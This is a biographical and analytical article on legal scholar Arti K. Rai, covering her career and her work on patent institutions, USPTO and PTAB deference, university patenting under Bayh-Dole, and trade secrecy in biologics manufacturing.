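# Arti K. Rai: career and work on patents, biomedical innovation and AI

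## Education, legal practice, and academic and public posts

Arti K. Rai is an American legal scholar and the Elvin R. Latty Distinguished Professor of Law at Duke University. She writes about patents, administrative law (the rules government agencies must follow and the power of courts to check them) and how new drugs reach patients. In 2009–2010 she ran the policy office of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the Commerce Department agency that examines and grants patents.

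AI came into this work through medicine. Companies now use AI to propose drug molecules, and hospitals use machine-learning software to advise doctors. Patent law affects who can own such a molecule or program, how much evidence they need first, and how much they must publish in exchange. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, published on the trade site IPWatchdog, Quinn (2026) warned that AI could help deliver new medicines but also weaken the economic basis for discovering them.

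### How a US patent works

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Suppose a chemist makes a molecule nobody has made before, compound A, and finds that it blocks an arthritis-linked enzyme in cells grown in a dish. The chemist's employer sends the USPTO an application with two main parts, a written description and a set of claims. The description explains to a skilled reader how to make compound A and what to use it for. The claims are numbered sentences that mark the boundary of the right. Claim 1 might cover the molecule itself, identified by its chemical structure, and claim 2 might cover giving it to a patient with arthritis. A rival who sells a different arthritis drug does not infringe either claim.

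Besides claiming compound A itself, companies usually add a broader claim, built on a formula in which some of the atoms can vary. It covers thousands of similar molecules, most of which nobody has ever made. The broader claim keeps out more rivals but is easier to challenge, because a single known molecule that fits the formula can invalidate it.

An examiner at the USPTO then searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents, publications and other public knowledge, and compares each claim with it. The invention must have utility, meaning a real use. Treating arthritis qualifies, and the company does not have to prove that the drug works in people. The invention must also have novelty. If a ten-year-old article in an obscure journal already describes compound A and how to make it, claim 1 fails, even if the chemist never saw the article. The hardest disputes tend to be over nonobviousness.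 The examiner might find an older patent on a molecule that differs from compound A by one small group of atoms, and conclude that a skilled chemist would have tried the change. The company can narrow its claim or show that the change had a surprising result, such as ten times the potency. Several rounds of this are normal and often take two years or more.

If the examiner accepts the claims, the USPTO issues a patent that normally expires 20 years after the filing date. The company still cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separately approves it after trials in patients. Those trials usually begin years after the patent filing, and many patented molecules fail in them.

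Examiners have at most a few working days for each application, and they miss things. A manufacturer that wants to sell a generic copy of compound A can argue in a federal trial court that the patent is invalid, usually as a defence when the owner sues. It can also ask the USPTO's own tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), to cancel the claims because of prior art that the examiner overlooked. Post-grant review, used here to mean any such challenge inside the agency, generally costs less than a trial and ends sooner. Appeals from the trial courts and the PTAB go to one specialised court, the Federal Circuit. The agency route has recently narrowed. Lemley, Malone and Srejovic, in *Brief of Amici Curiae 38 Intellectual Property Law Professors*, told the Supreme Court in 2026 that a new USPTO policy protecting the "settled expectations" of patent owners puts most patents out of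 the PTAB's reach.

### Education and legal practice

According to the curriculum vitae that Duke Law School publishes, Rai earned a degree in biochemistry and history from Harvard College in 1987 and won a science award for research on the genetic origins of retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. She then spent a year as a student at Harvard Medical School, where she won another award, for research on how studies of biomedical innovation used cost-benefit analysis. She moved to Harvard Law School, where she was on the winning team in the moot court competition, and graduated in 1991.

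Rai's first legal job, in 1991–1992, was a clerkship in San Francisco with Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California. Rai drafted opinions for Patel, including many in patent cases. From 1992 to 1994 she was an associate at the law firm Jenner & Block in Washington, where she concentrated on patent litigation and wrote briefs at every level of the federal courts up to the Supreme Court.

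In 1994–1995 Rai was a trial attorney in the Federal Programs Branch of the Justice Department, which defends government agencies when their decisions are challenged in court. Her cases involved Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Going by her CV, this was administrative law work and did not involve patents. But lawyers in that branch often argue about how far a judge should trust an agency's findings, and Rai later examined the same question in patent law, where the agency is the USPTO.

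### Teaching posts and the Center for Innovation Policy

Rai started teaching in 1995–1996 as a lecturer at the University of Chicago, with a joint appointment in the law school, the medical school and the graduate school of public policy. She spent the following year as a fellow in Harvard's Program in Ethics and the Professions. Her articles from this period deal as much with health care as with patents. For example, *Rationing Through Choice* (1997) proposed a new approach to cost-effectiveness analysis in medicine.

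Rai's first professorship was at the University of San Diego School of Law, from 1997 to 2001. Short biographies often omit it. The Federalist Society's contributor profile, *Arti Rai*, lists Harvard, Yale and the University of Pennsylvania as the other law schools where Rai has taught, although the Harvard and Yale posts were brief visits. American Scientist's *Arti Rai* includes San Diego but dates the move to Pennsylvania to 2000, a year earlier than the CV does. The omission matters for tracing Rai's ideas, because two early statements of them date from the San Diego years. *Regulating Scientific Research* (1999) examined intellectual property and the norms of science, and *Addressing the Patent Gold Rush* (2000) examined how much weight courts should give to the USPTO's refusals of patents.

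After two years as an assistant professor at Pennsylvania, Rai joined Duke as a full professor in 2003. She visited Yale in the autumn of 2004 and Harvard in January 2007, and has held the Latty chair since 2008. Duke University's *Arti K. Rai* also lists her as a core faculty member of Duke-Margolis, the university's health policy institute, since 2019.

In 2014 Rai became founding director of the Center for Innovation Policy at Duke Law School, which she now directs with Stuart Benjamin, her colleague and frequent co-author. Duke Law School, in *The Center for Innovation Policy*, describes it as a forum for independent analysis of policies that promote technological innovation and serve long-term social welfare. The centre holds events and publishes white papers, and covers a wider range of subjects than Rai's own work. Recent events have covered the 2022 law that put $52 billion into computer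 chips, the First Amendment and social media, and quantum computing. A 2018 white paper by Stephen Merrill documented how US public funding for the physical sciences and engineering had lagged since the end of the Cold War, relative to both the economy and funding for biology and medicine. In March 2026 the centre's calendar included a panel on AI and artists' rights, in memory of James Donald Smith, a former chief judge of the PTAB, which Rai was scheduled to introduce.

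Outside funders have paid for much of the research. The CV's selected list names these grants:

| Years | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy | Collaborative research models in genomics |
| 2007–2009 | Kauffman Foundation | Technology transfer in software |
| 2008–2009 | Chatham House (UK) | Intellectual property and green innovation |
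| 2010–2015 | NIH | "Genomics as information" |
| 2016–2018 | National Science Foundation and Kauffman Foundation | Decline in US investment in basic research |
| 2019–2020 | Greenwall Foundation | Health-related machine learning software |
| 2020–2021 | Arnold Ventures | Innovation incentives and drug pricing |
| 2024–2025 | Arnold Ventures | Drug manufacturing processes, patents and access |

The American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Rai, Arti K* also lists the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, as a funder. The listed funders are all public bodies, foundations or research institutes. None is a drug company, which is relevant because Rai's work often criticises how drug companies use patents. However, Arnold Ventures is a philanthropy with its own position on the industry, and it works to lower drug prices.

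### Advising government

Rai returned to the Commerce Department in March 2021 and served until December as a senior adviser in its Office of General Counsel. She advised on Executive Order 14036, "Promoting Competition in the American Economy", in which President Joe Biden directed federal agencies to use their powers to promote competition. She also worked on intellectual property projects at the USPTO and two other Commerce agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Economic Development Administration.

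Rai's other public roles were part-time. From 2012 to 2016 she sat on the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research, which advises the NIH institute that funds genomics. From 2013 to 2017 she was a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends improvements. She returned there as a consultant in 2021–2022. Her CV also lists a seat since 2020 on the Polaris Advisory Council, which advises the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and research arm of Congress. She did shorter work as an expert for California's Department of Justice in 2019–2020, on a possible antitrust challenge to the merger of the drug makers AbbVie and Allergan, based on the theory that a merger can harm competition in research as well as in sales. In 2024 she was a consultant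 to the White House cybersecurity office.

### Work for the National Academies

The National Academies are private, nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science and medicine. Rai served on two of their study committees. These committees write by consensus, so their recommendations are the joint work of all the members.

The first committee took up the data from clinical trials. When a company or university tests a drug in patients, it may publish a summary, late or never, and keep the underlying records. Other researchers then cannot check the result or reuse the data. Twenty-three sponsors, 17 of them drug companies, asked the Institute of Medicine for principles and a practical framework for sharing such data responsibly. The 13 members included Rai, the editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the chief medical officer of Johnson & Johnson. Their report,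 the Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), proposed that sharing become the expected norm and attached deadlines to it:

- A plan for sharing the data should be public before the first patient enrols.
- Summary results should follow within 12 months of the trial's end.
- The full data set, with the protocol and the analysis code, should follow within 18 months of the trial's end. If the trial supports an application to a regulator and the product wins approval, the deadline is 30 days after approval or 18 months after the trial, whichever is later.
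- The data behind a published article should be available within six months of publication.

The six-month figure was a compromise. The committee thought immediate release was best for science but accepted that there were practical obstacles for now. Companies also write long clinical study reports for regulators. These help outsiders understand why a drug was approved, but competitors can use them too, so the committee recommended releasing the reports after the regulatory decision, with confidential commercial material redacted. For sensitive data, it recommended binding contracts for users and, where requests need review, an independent panel with lay members instead of review by the company that ran the trial.

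The Institute of Medicine committee's recommendations were advisory. The committee saw its task as setting professional standards, and acknowledged that no existing authority could enforce them on everyone involved. *Arti Rai, Elvin R. Latty Professor of Law, Duke University* (2016) is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's note of a conversation with Rai about data sharing and the regulation of late-stage medical research. The National Academies' *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* workshop in November 2019 reviewed what had changed since the committee's report.

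Rai's second committee, in 2019–2020, studied software and data from federal laboratories. Her CV calls the study "Accelerating Commercialization from the Federal Labs"; the National Academies published the report as *Advancing Commercialization of Digital Products from Federal Laboratories* (2021). NIST funded the study to learn what kept these products from reaching the market. The ten-member committee found that contractors running federal laboratories can hold copyright in the software they write, but laboratories run by the government itself cannot, because the Copyright Act excludes works of the federal government. Some government-run laboratories had turned to contracts or trade secrecy to keep control of their code, and the committee thought this might discourage innovation more broadly.

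The National Academies committee started from the principle that most federal data and software should be free for anyone to use. But some software needs costly development before anyone can sell it, and a firm may refuse to pay for that without exclusive rights. The committee therefore recommended that Congress consider allowing copyright in future software from government-run laboratories, under strict conditions. Before granting an exclusive licence, a laboratory would have to weigh it against open release, announce it publicly and consider comments. The licence would normally last no more than ten years. The committee also wanted far better records, because agencies reported patents and licences but had almost no information on what happened to software that laboratories gave away.

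Rai's CV also lists her as a member of the National Academies' *Forum on Drug Discovery, Development, and Translation* from 2020. Since 2005 the forum has brought together officials, companies, academics, journals and patient groups several times a year. It also holds public workshops, including one on AI in regenerative medicine, held with a sister forum, whose proceedings came out in 2026. Its sponsors include drug companies and NIH institutes, and it is not allowed to issue recommendations. The forum's current roster does not include Rai, so her membership has apparently ended.

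Rai's posts at Duke seem unchanged in 2026. Duke Law School's *News Archives* for the year contain no new appointment for Rai, only comments to the press about BioNTech's patent suit against Moderna, patent extensions that could delay generic semaglutide in the United States for a long time, and recent policy changes at the USPTO. Rai argued that the USPTO changes shield problematic patents from scrutiny and that Congress must address them.

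## Who should decide whether a patent is valid

Rai's complaint about the recent USPTO changes follows from an argument she has been making since 2000. Anyone who judges a patent has to settle technical facts, such as what a skilled chemist already knew on a given date. The underlying economic question is whether anyone would have made or developed the invention without a patent. Examiners, the PTAB, trial courts and the Federal Circuit are not equally good at these tasks, and Rai thinks the American system has divided the tasks badly among them.

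### Genes, refusals and deference

Rai developed the argument using gene patents as her example. Each group of three chemical units in a gene codes for one amino acid, the building block of a protein. By the early 1990s, a laboratory that knew even part of a protein's amino acid sequence could use routine methods to find its gene, so the USPTO refused to patent such genes because it considered them obvious. The Federal Circuit overruled the USPTO in *In re Deuel* (1995), holding that a DNA sequence was obvious only if the prior art contained a structurally similar one, even if known methods could be used to find the sequence.

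That rule is sensible for ordinary chemicals, because chemists have few other ways to predict how a new compound will behave. But a biologist can work back from a protein to its gene without knowing a similar gene. In *Addressing the Patent Gold Rush*, Rai thought the court had misunderstood the science, and pointed out that the judge who wrote the opinions had a doctorate in chemistry, not molecular biology. Meanwhile, companies were filing applications on hundreds of thousands of DNA sequences.

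Rai's remedy was deference, in which a court asks only whether an agency's findings or legal views were reasonable instead of deciding the question afresh. She thought the refusals of gene patents would probably have passed that test. Obviousness is mostly a matter of fact, she argued, and the USPTO employs thousands of specialists, while an appeals court has a few judges who cannot be trained in every science.

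A natural objection to giving the patent office more power is that it had incentives to grant patents. Examiners earned credit for finishing applications, and granting one is quicker than refusing it. Applicants' fees also fund the agency. It had granted Amazon a patent on buying things online with a single click, even though experts thought the idea obvious.

Rai replied that these pressures all favour granting patents. She argued that the agency's mistakes will therefore be grants, so courts can trust it more when it refuses. This is a good argument for trusting refusals, though a hurried examiner can also refuse wrongly. It gives no reason to trust grants, and Rai did not claim that it did. To improve those, she wanted more and better examiners, different incentives, and a procedure that let competitors submit prior art the examiner had missed.

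Rai's 2003 article, *Engaging Facts and Policy*, extended the discussion to trial courts. She argued, as she later summarized it in *Patent Institutions*, that when Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982, it put expertise only at the appellate level, although many of the hardest questions are about facts that lower tribunals have to find. One result was wasted work. The Federal Circuit decided afresh what a patent claim meant, and it reversed about a third of the interpretations it reviewed. If it did so after a full trial, the trial court had to decide validity and infringement again. Rai argued that with more expertise in the lower tribunals, the appeals court would have no reason to find facts itself or to rely on rigid rules that ignored economic policy.

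The fullest version came four years later in *Who's Afraid of the APA?* (Benjamin and Rai, 2007). It started from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Rai had worked with at the Justice Department. The Federal Circuit had denied that the act governed its review of the USPTO until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999). Under the ordinary rules, courts defer heavily to an agency's findings of fact and usually less to its views on law and policy. Benjamin and Rai thought this was about right because agencies know more than judges but are easier for an industry to win over, and lobbyists care most about broad legal and policy decisions. They suspected the Federal Circuit of a similar bias, since it hears constantly from patent lawyers, who generally want a strong patent system.

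They made one adjustment for patents, giving refusals more deference than grants. An examiner had about 18 hours per application and carried the burden of showing that the applicant did not deserve a patent. A refusal also had to survive an internal appeal before it reached the Federal Circuit, and in 2004 the USPTO's appeal board upheld only 37.1% of the refusals it reviewed. That rate suggests that examiners' contested refusals were often wrong, but also that the board reviewed them critically, so the refusals it upheld deserved some deference.

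To test whether changing the standard would affect how judges rule, Benjamin and Rai compared Federal Circuit rulings on the USPTO's fact-finding from two five-year periods, one before *Zurko* and one after the court had accepted it. The share of findings that the court upheld rose from about two-thirds to 81%. They acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

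### One disputed patent, two routes

The broad claim in the earlier example covers thousands of relatives of compound A. If a rival sells one of them, the owner might sue. The rival might then find an old article, which the examiner never saw, describing a molecule that fits the formula.

In a trial court, a patent is presumed valid, and a rival must prove a claim invalid by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard. A jury with no scientific training may decide whether the rival's evidence meets that standard. Benjamin and Rai cited estimates that a case costs $5 million to $7 million if it goes through a full trial.

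Under the system in force since 2012, the rival can also take the article to the PTAB. Three administrative judges with technical and legal training decide whether to cancel the claim, normally within a year of taking the case. The rival only has to show that the claim is more likely invalid than not. The rival could therefore lose in court but win at the PTAB with the same article. The PTAB does not decide infringement or damages, so if the claim survives, the parties go back to court.

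A successful challenge on either route helps every company that wants to sell a similar molecule, including those that paid nothing towards it. If the challenge fails, a rule called estoppel usually stops only the challenger from raising the same points again. Companies therefore bring fewer challenges than would be good for the public.

To address this problem, Benjamin and Rai proposed that if the USPTO upheld a patent after a trial-like hearing, courts should defer to that result no matter who challenged the patent next. A failed challenge would then hurt all the competitors, giving them a reason to help the first challenger with evidence. The deference would cover only evidence the agency had considered, so a company with new prior art could still use it to challenge the patent.

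They also thought deference would discourage further lawsuits over patents that survived. To show what that might be worth, they extended a calculation by the economists Bronwyn Hall and Dietmar Harhoff, which assumed that each lawsuit cost $2 million and that every revoked patent would otherwise have ended up in court:

| Cost of a review | Share of patents revoked | Benefit per $1, counting only revoked patents | Benefit per $1, if survivors also face 25% less litigation |
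|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 35% (European rate) | $7.00 | $10.25 |
| $500,000 | 11% (rate in an older USPTO procedure) | $0.44 | $1.33 |

In the second row, revocations save 11% of $2 million, or $220,000, which is less than the review costs. Avoided lawsuits over the surviving 89% save another $445,000, which brings the total savings above the cost of the review. But the 25% is an assumption, and the case for an expensive review depends on it.

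### The fight over continuation applications

Benjamin and Rai had named continuation applications as another reason that examiners give in. A continuation keeps the description and filing date of an earlier application but contains different claims. If the examiner refuses the broad claim on compound A's relatives, the company can accept a patent on compound A alone and keep filing continuations for the rest. It can also wait to see what rivals sell and then write claims that cover those products, provided the original description supports them. According to Rai's *Patent Institutions*, no other patent office in the world allows an unlimited number of continuations.

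In August 2007 the USPTO issued rules that limited applicants to two continuations and one request for further examination, unless they explained why they could not have presented the new material earlier. The rules also required extra work from anyone who filed more than 25 claims. The inventor Triantafyllos Tafas and the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline sued, and a federal judge in Virginia blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect.

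The legal question was whether the USPTO had the power to make the rules. Congress lets the agency regulate its own procedure, but not the substance of patent law. The trial judge ruled in April 2008 that the rules were substantive and therefore void. In March 2009 a divided Federal Circuit panel called them procedural, but found that the limit on continuations still conflicted with the Patent Act. The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but never did so because the USPTO withdrew the rules in October under its new director, David Kappos.

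Rai had backed the agency in a brief by law professors. It became known as the "dirty dozen" brief, according to the blog post *Arti Rai Heads to USPTO; More Patent Reform News*. The argument for the rules was that each repeat application takes up time that examiners could spend on new ones, and that a refusal has little effect if the applicant can always apply again.

Patent lawyers disagreed. When rumours spread in September 2009 that Rai was about to join the USPTO, Gene Quinn argued in IPWatchdog's *Professor Arti Rai to the Patent Office?* that her support for the rules should disqualify her. A former director had told Congress that the rules would affect perhaps 5,000 applications a year, but Quinn replied that those would be the most commercially important ones. He also objected that Rai wanted the courts to give the agency a rulemaking power that Congress had declined to grant, and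 that the White House was placing a friend of President Barack Obama in a policy job without Senate confirmation. Some readers added that she was an academic who had never worked as a registered patent attorney. Another reader defended her, writing that she and Kappos both understood that patents exist for the public and not only for patent lawyers.

Quinn's point about the 5,000 applications has merit because companies file most persistently on the inventions worth most to them, but a wrongly granted patent also does the most harm in those cases. The critics had a stronger argument on legal authority, since even the panel that called the rules procedural rejected the limit on continuations. The USPTO has since turned to fees. Since January 2025, it has charged an extra $2,700 for a continuation filed more than six years after the original application, and $4,000 for one filed more than nine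 years after.

### At the USPTO, 2009–2010

The appointment went ahead. *USPTO Taps Duke Patent Professor For Adviser Role* (Coe, 2009) reported it on 21 October, about two weeks after the agency dropped the rules. Rai's office dealt with Congress, foreign governments and the enforcement of intellectual property rights abroad, and advised on trade agreements. Earlier heads of the office did not have "policy" in their title. Quinn, who spent a day at the agency in July 2010, described Rai in IPWatchdog's *Behind the Scenes* as one of a small group with whom Kappos tested ideas. He now found her "cordial" and "knowledgeable", but still disagreed with her on several issues.

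Much of the work concerned a patent reform bill that Congress had been debating in various forms since 2005. In April 2010 the Commerce Department published *Patent Reform*, a white paper by Rai, the USPTO's chief economist Stuart Graham and the department's chief economist Mark Doms. They argued that slow examination and doubtful patents were holding back innovation and jobs, and that Congress should let the USPTO set its own fees and create a cheaper way to challenge patents. Rai defended these proposals in public. The paper was part of the administration's campaign for the bill, not neutral research. At least 12 senators had written to Patrick Leahy, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, warning that the bill would allow repeated attacks on the same patent in both the agency and the courts.

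Rai's CV says she "established" the USPTO's Office of the Chief Economist, while *The Future of Scientific Innovation*, an interview with her in The Regulatory Review, says she helped to establish it. The office's first head, Graham, came from Georgia Tech, and one of his priorities was measuring how intellectual property affects investment, jobs and growth. Rai said in the interview that the USPTO had no dedicated group of economists before then, unlike other agencies with an economic mission. The office has since published research and large sets of patent data, and has advised the agency on its backlog and on patent quality. It also met a need Benjamin and Rai had identified in 2007, when they wrote that the USPTO should ideally have economic advisers if it was going to make policy decisions about patents.

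Rai resigned in August 2010 and returned to Duke, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Changes At USPTO, Sidley's Geneva Office* (2010) reported. Congress passed the America Invents Act in September 2011. Her part in it was analysis and advocacy. Many others also supported stronger review inside the agency, including the Federal Trade Commission, the National Academies and the main association of intellectual property lawyers.

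### What Congress enacted, and what happened to deference

The act created the PTAB and several kinds of post-grant review. The most used is inter partes review, in which anyone except the owner can challenge a patent using earlier patents and publications. It is available for almost the whole life of the patent, as Benjamin and Rai had wanted, although a company must file within a year of being sued. But Congress chose an estoppel rule close to the version they had criticised most, under which a challenger that loses cannot use in court any argument it raised or reasonably could have raised at the PTAB. Congress also left out their proposal for a voluntary, more rigorous examination that would earn a patent stronger protection in court.

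The act did not say how far courts should defer to the PTAB on questions of law. Rai and Melissa Wasserman, another patent scholar, argued that it gave the USPTO enough authority to earn deference on the standards of patentability. The courts never accepted this argument, which Picozzi (2014) discussed. In 2011 the Supreme Court also confirmed that a challenger in court needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a granted patent. The result is nearly the reverse of what Rai had recommended. A patent that an examiner approved in a few hours gets strong protection, while the PTAB's legal conclusions after a full hearing get no deference. Gugliuzza (2022) called this patent law's "deference paradox" and considered changes to both the presumption of validity and the treatment of PTAB rulings.

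In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2000 Rai had expected the Court to apply *Chevron* to the USPTO's refusals, and the 2007 proposal relied on it for deference on law. Courts still defer to agencies' findings of fact, and the argument for deference was always stronger on facts than on law. Rai told The Regulatory Review that courts now give the USPTO's legal views little or no deference, but that its evaluations still carry weight because they depend so much on facts.

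In 2009, after the Supreme Court had told it to apply the obviousness test less rigidly, the Federal Circuit upheld the patent office's refusal of a gene patent. It had overturned similar refusals in the 1990s. The court reached the new result by changing the substance of the law rather than by deferring to the patent office.

### Parallel cases and the 30-month stay

Benjamin and Rai had hoped that post-grant review would replace many lawsuits. To see how companies were using it, Rai, Saurabh Vishnubhakat and Jay Kesan collected the petitions filed up to mid-2015 and matched them with lawsuits over the same patents. They found in *Strategic Decision Making in Dual PTAB and District Court Proceedings* (2016) that 86.8% of the challenged patents were also litigated in federal court. In roughly 70% of cases, the company seeking inter partes review had already been sued on the patent.

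So the PTAB mostly handles patents already in dispute. It can still save some litigation, because a judge can pause a lawsuit while the PTAB decides, and a cancelled claim usually ends the case. But companies were not using it mainly to cancel bad patents before anyone sued. The overlap also meant that the PTAB and a court could interpret the same claim differently. The USPTO cited the 86.8% figure in 2018, when it told the PTAB to interpret claims by the same method as the courts.

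Drug patents looked like a good test because a few of them can protect a product worth billions of dollars. In 2022 Rai and Vishnubhakat published two studies of them with Jorge Lemus and Erik Hovenkamp. One compared the agency and the courts as places to challenge drug patents, and the other examined whether the PTAB had affected settlements and the arrival of generics. Rai concluded that the PTAB had not given generic manufacturers the simpler alternative to court that it might have, and she partly blames a rule unrelated to the USPTO.

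Suppose a generic company asks the FDA to approve a copy of compound A and states that the patent is invalid. If the patent owner sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot give final approval for 30 months. A trial court can end this stay early by ruling the patent invalid, even if the owner appeals. Because a PTAB ruling does not end the stay, a generic company that wins at the PTAB in month 18 may still have to wait for the court or for month 30. It therefore has less reason to go to the PTAB.

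In the 2025 interview Rai proposed that Congress change the law so that the stay ends once the PTAB invalidates the patent. This would give the PTAB's decision the same immediate effect as a trial court's. The Federal Circuit might later restore the patent after a cheap generic had reached pharmacies, but current law already allows for that risk when a trial court invalidates a patent. The change would not help where several patents protect a drug and the generic company has successfully challenged only one of them.

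It would also help only if the PTAB agreed to hear the challenge, which has become less likely. Under the "settled expectations" policy that the USPTO adopted in 2025, the agency can refuse a petition because the patent has been in force too long, usually about six years. Benjamin and Rai argued in 2007 that challenges should stay available throughout a patent's life, because companies often learn only late which patents matter. This is clearest with drug patents. Compound A might spend most of a decade in trials before anyone sells it, and a generic company has little reason to attack the patent until there is a market to enter.

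Vishnubhakat (2017), one of Rai's co-authors, had already criticised the USPTO for resisting court review of its choices about which cases to hear, and said the results included damage to stable patent rights. The agency's discretion over cases now benefits patent owners.

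## Secrecy in biomedical research and the first writing on AI

The argument about examiners and judges concerns what happens after someone applies for a patent. A year before she took it up, Rai asked whether university biologists should seek patents at all.

### The sharing norms of science

Sociologists such as Robert Merton described the norms that scientists believe they should follow. Scientists should judge a claim on the evidence, whoever made it, treat discoveries as belonging to the whole community, put truth ahead of personal gain, and test each other's results. Rebecca Eisenberg (1987), a patent scholar who later worked with Rai, compared these norms with intellectual property law. She thought trade secrecy was a poor fit for basic research because it keeps new knowledge from other scientists. Patents require disclosure, but she worried that they could also interfere with the norms.

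In *Regulating Scientific Research* (1999), Rai added two norms to the list: scientists should be free to choose their own research and criticise others, and they should contribute something original. She argued that before 1980 the norms discouraged biologists from claiming property rights in basic research, and that they were rewarded with recognition. Around 1980 Congress and the courts made patents on such research much easier to get, and in Rai's view the sharing norms then eroded.

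A university that patents a cell line many laboratories need could refuse to license it to a researcher whose theory competes with its own scientists' work. Even a willing owner may ask too much, because nobody yet knows what the cell line is worth, and a project that uses a dozen patented tools requires a separate negotiation for each. Rai wanted new laws and a renewed professional norm to keep patents out of basic biology.

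Kieff (2001), in *Facilitating Scientific Research*, replied that the earlier community was never so selfless. Scientists fought over credit as others fight over property, and they may have sought few patents only because the courts were hostile to patents. Kieff also thought Rai had made the wrong comparison. Without patents, a senior scientist who sits on grant and promotion committees can still block a junior scientist with a rival theory, whereas a patent lets the junior scientist go to investors instead.

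That is a good point about a junior scientist who owns a patent, but it does not help one who needs someone else's patent. Kieff's evidence on funding is also limited. Private industry was the largest funder of American biotechnology research by 1990, but the science had also become far more useful to industry by then. Kieff did cite a National Research Council collection that credited American patent law with part of the country's lead over others. Rai replied in the same issue with *Evolving Scientific Norms and Intellectual Property Rights*, then worked with Eisenberg on the more specific question of the rules for government-funded research.

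### What universities may patent under the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own patents on what they invent with federal money. Congress left out large businesses because critics objected to giving them monopolies at taxpayers' expense. President Ronald Reagan then extended the policy to large businesses by executive order, and Congress later amended the statute (Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan 2018, *Universities*).

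The reasoning behind the Bayh-Dole Act fits a new drug, because few companies will pay for years of trials if rivals can copy the result. It fits research tools less well, since other laboratories can use a cell line or a gene sequence as soon as it exists. In *The Public and the Private in Biopharmaceutical Research*, a 2001 draft, Rai and Eisenberg contrasted the drug industry's long reliance on ownership with the open tradition of biomedical research. Their finished article, *Bayh-Dole Reform and the Progress of Biomedicine* (2003), proposed letting the agencies that fund research decide where patents would help.

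One of their examples was a patent on research at Harvard, MIT and the Whitehead Institute into NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes involved in inflammation. The claims covered methods of reducing the protein's activity with any drug. In 2002 Ariad, the company with the exclusive licence, sued Eli Lilly over drugs that Lilly had developed itself. The Federal Circuit invalidated the claims in 2010 because the inventors had not adequately described molecules that would reduce the protein's activity.

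The Bayh-Dole Act gives agencies two ways to intervene, and Rai and Eisenberg thought both were too hard to use. An agency can change who gets the patent rights if it finds "exceptional circumstances", a rule that the Department of Energy still describes as in force. It can also "march in" later and make the owner license the patent to others, but the owner can often delay this until its court appeals end. No agency had marched in by about 2016, when the Congressional Research Service published *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. Rai and Eisenberg wanted Congress to drop the "exceptional circumstances" requirement and let march-in orders take effect before appeals end. They trusted the NIH more than universities with these choices, because a university earns money from its licences.

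The evidence on how much harm the patents did was mixed. In *The Bayh-Dole Act Redux*, Latker (2003) discussed Rai and Eisenberg's article alongside a study by John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen. Drawing on 70 interviews, Walsh and his colleagues found that patents seldom stopped a project, because researchers took licences, worked around the patents or ignored them. Rai and Eisenberg doubted that this could last. In a 2002 case against Duke University, the Federal Circuit had held that academic research gets almost no exemption from infringement.

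A more recent objection is that the slow procedures Rai and Eisenberg wanted to remove also protect universities from pressure by federal agencies. In August 2025, during a wider political dispute with Harvard, the Commerce Department threatened to use the act to take control of the university's federally funded patents.

### Secret processes for making biologics

Unlike a patent, which expires, a trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it. Rai and Nicholson Price, a legal scholar at the University of Michigan, found an important example in biologics, which are drugs made in living cells, such as insulin and the antibodies in many cancer and arthritis treatments.

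Copying compound A is fairly simple. A generic company can work out its structure, make the molecule by its own method and show that the two versions are identical. Suppose the same employer also sells antibody B, which it makes by inserting a gene into hamster cells, growing them in steel tanks and purifying the antibody they release. The cells attach sugars to the antibody in a pattern that depends on the cell line, the nutrients, the temperature and other conditions. A different pattern can make the drug less effective or provoke an immune reaction.

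The patent on antibody B does not have to explain how to run that factory. Companies file early, often before they have settled on a commercial process, and cannot add later findings to the description. They describe the process in detail to the FDA, but the agency keeps that information confidential. So when the patent expires, competitors may copy the antibody, but they do not know how the company makes it.

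A competitor therefore buys vials of antibody B, analyses them, develops its own cells and adjusts the conditions until the product is close enough for the FDA to approve it as a "biosimilar". The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that this takes eight to ten years and costs $100 million to $200 million, compared with $1 million to $5 million for an ordinary generic. Few companies can afford it, so prices fall less than they would with more competitors.

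In *Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation* (2015), Price and Rai proposed giving the original manufacturers incentives to release the manufacturing information they had filed with the FDA. Manufacturing know-how is usually hard to hand over because much of it exists only in the habits of experienced staff, but FDA rules had already made these companies write it down. Releasing it would help competitors and scientists who want to understand why small changes in a process alter the drug. Offering incentives also avoids a legal problem, since the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets submitted to an agency can be property that the government must pay to take.

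Even with the filings, a competitor would still have to build a factory, create a cell line and deal with any remaining patents. The main patent on the arthritis antibody Humira expired in 2016, but biosimilars reached the US market only in 2023, largely because of settlements over its many other patents.

Some of those other patents cover manufacturing processes, and companies file them years after the drug goes on sale. Price and Rai examined these patents in *How Logically Impossible Patents Block Biosimilars* (2019). A company generally cannot patent a process if it has been selling the product of that process for more than a year, even if it kept the process secret. The Federal Circuit confirmed this in 2024. So a late patent on the process the company has always used should be invalid. If the patent covers a newer process, a competitor should be free to use the old one. But an examiner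 cannot easily tell which process the patent covers, because the evidence is in confidential FDA files.

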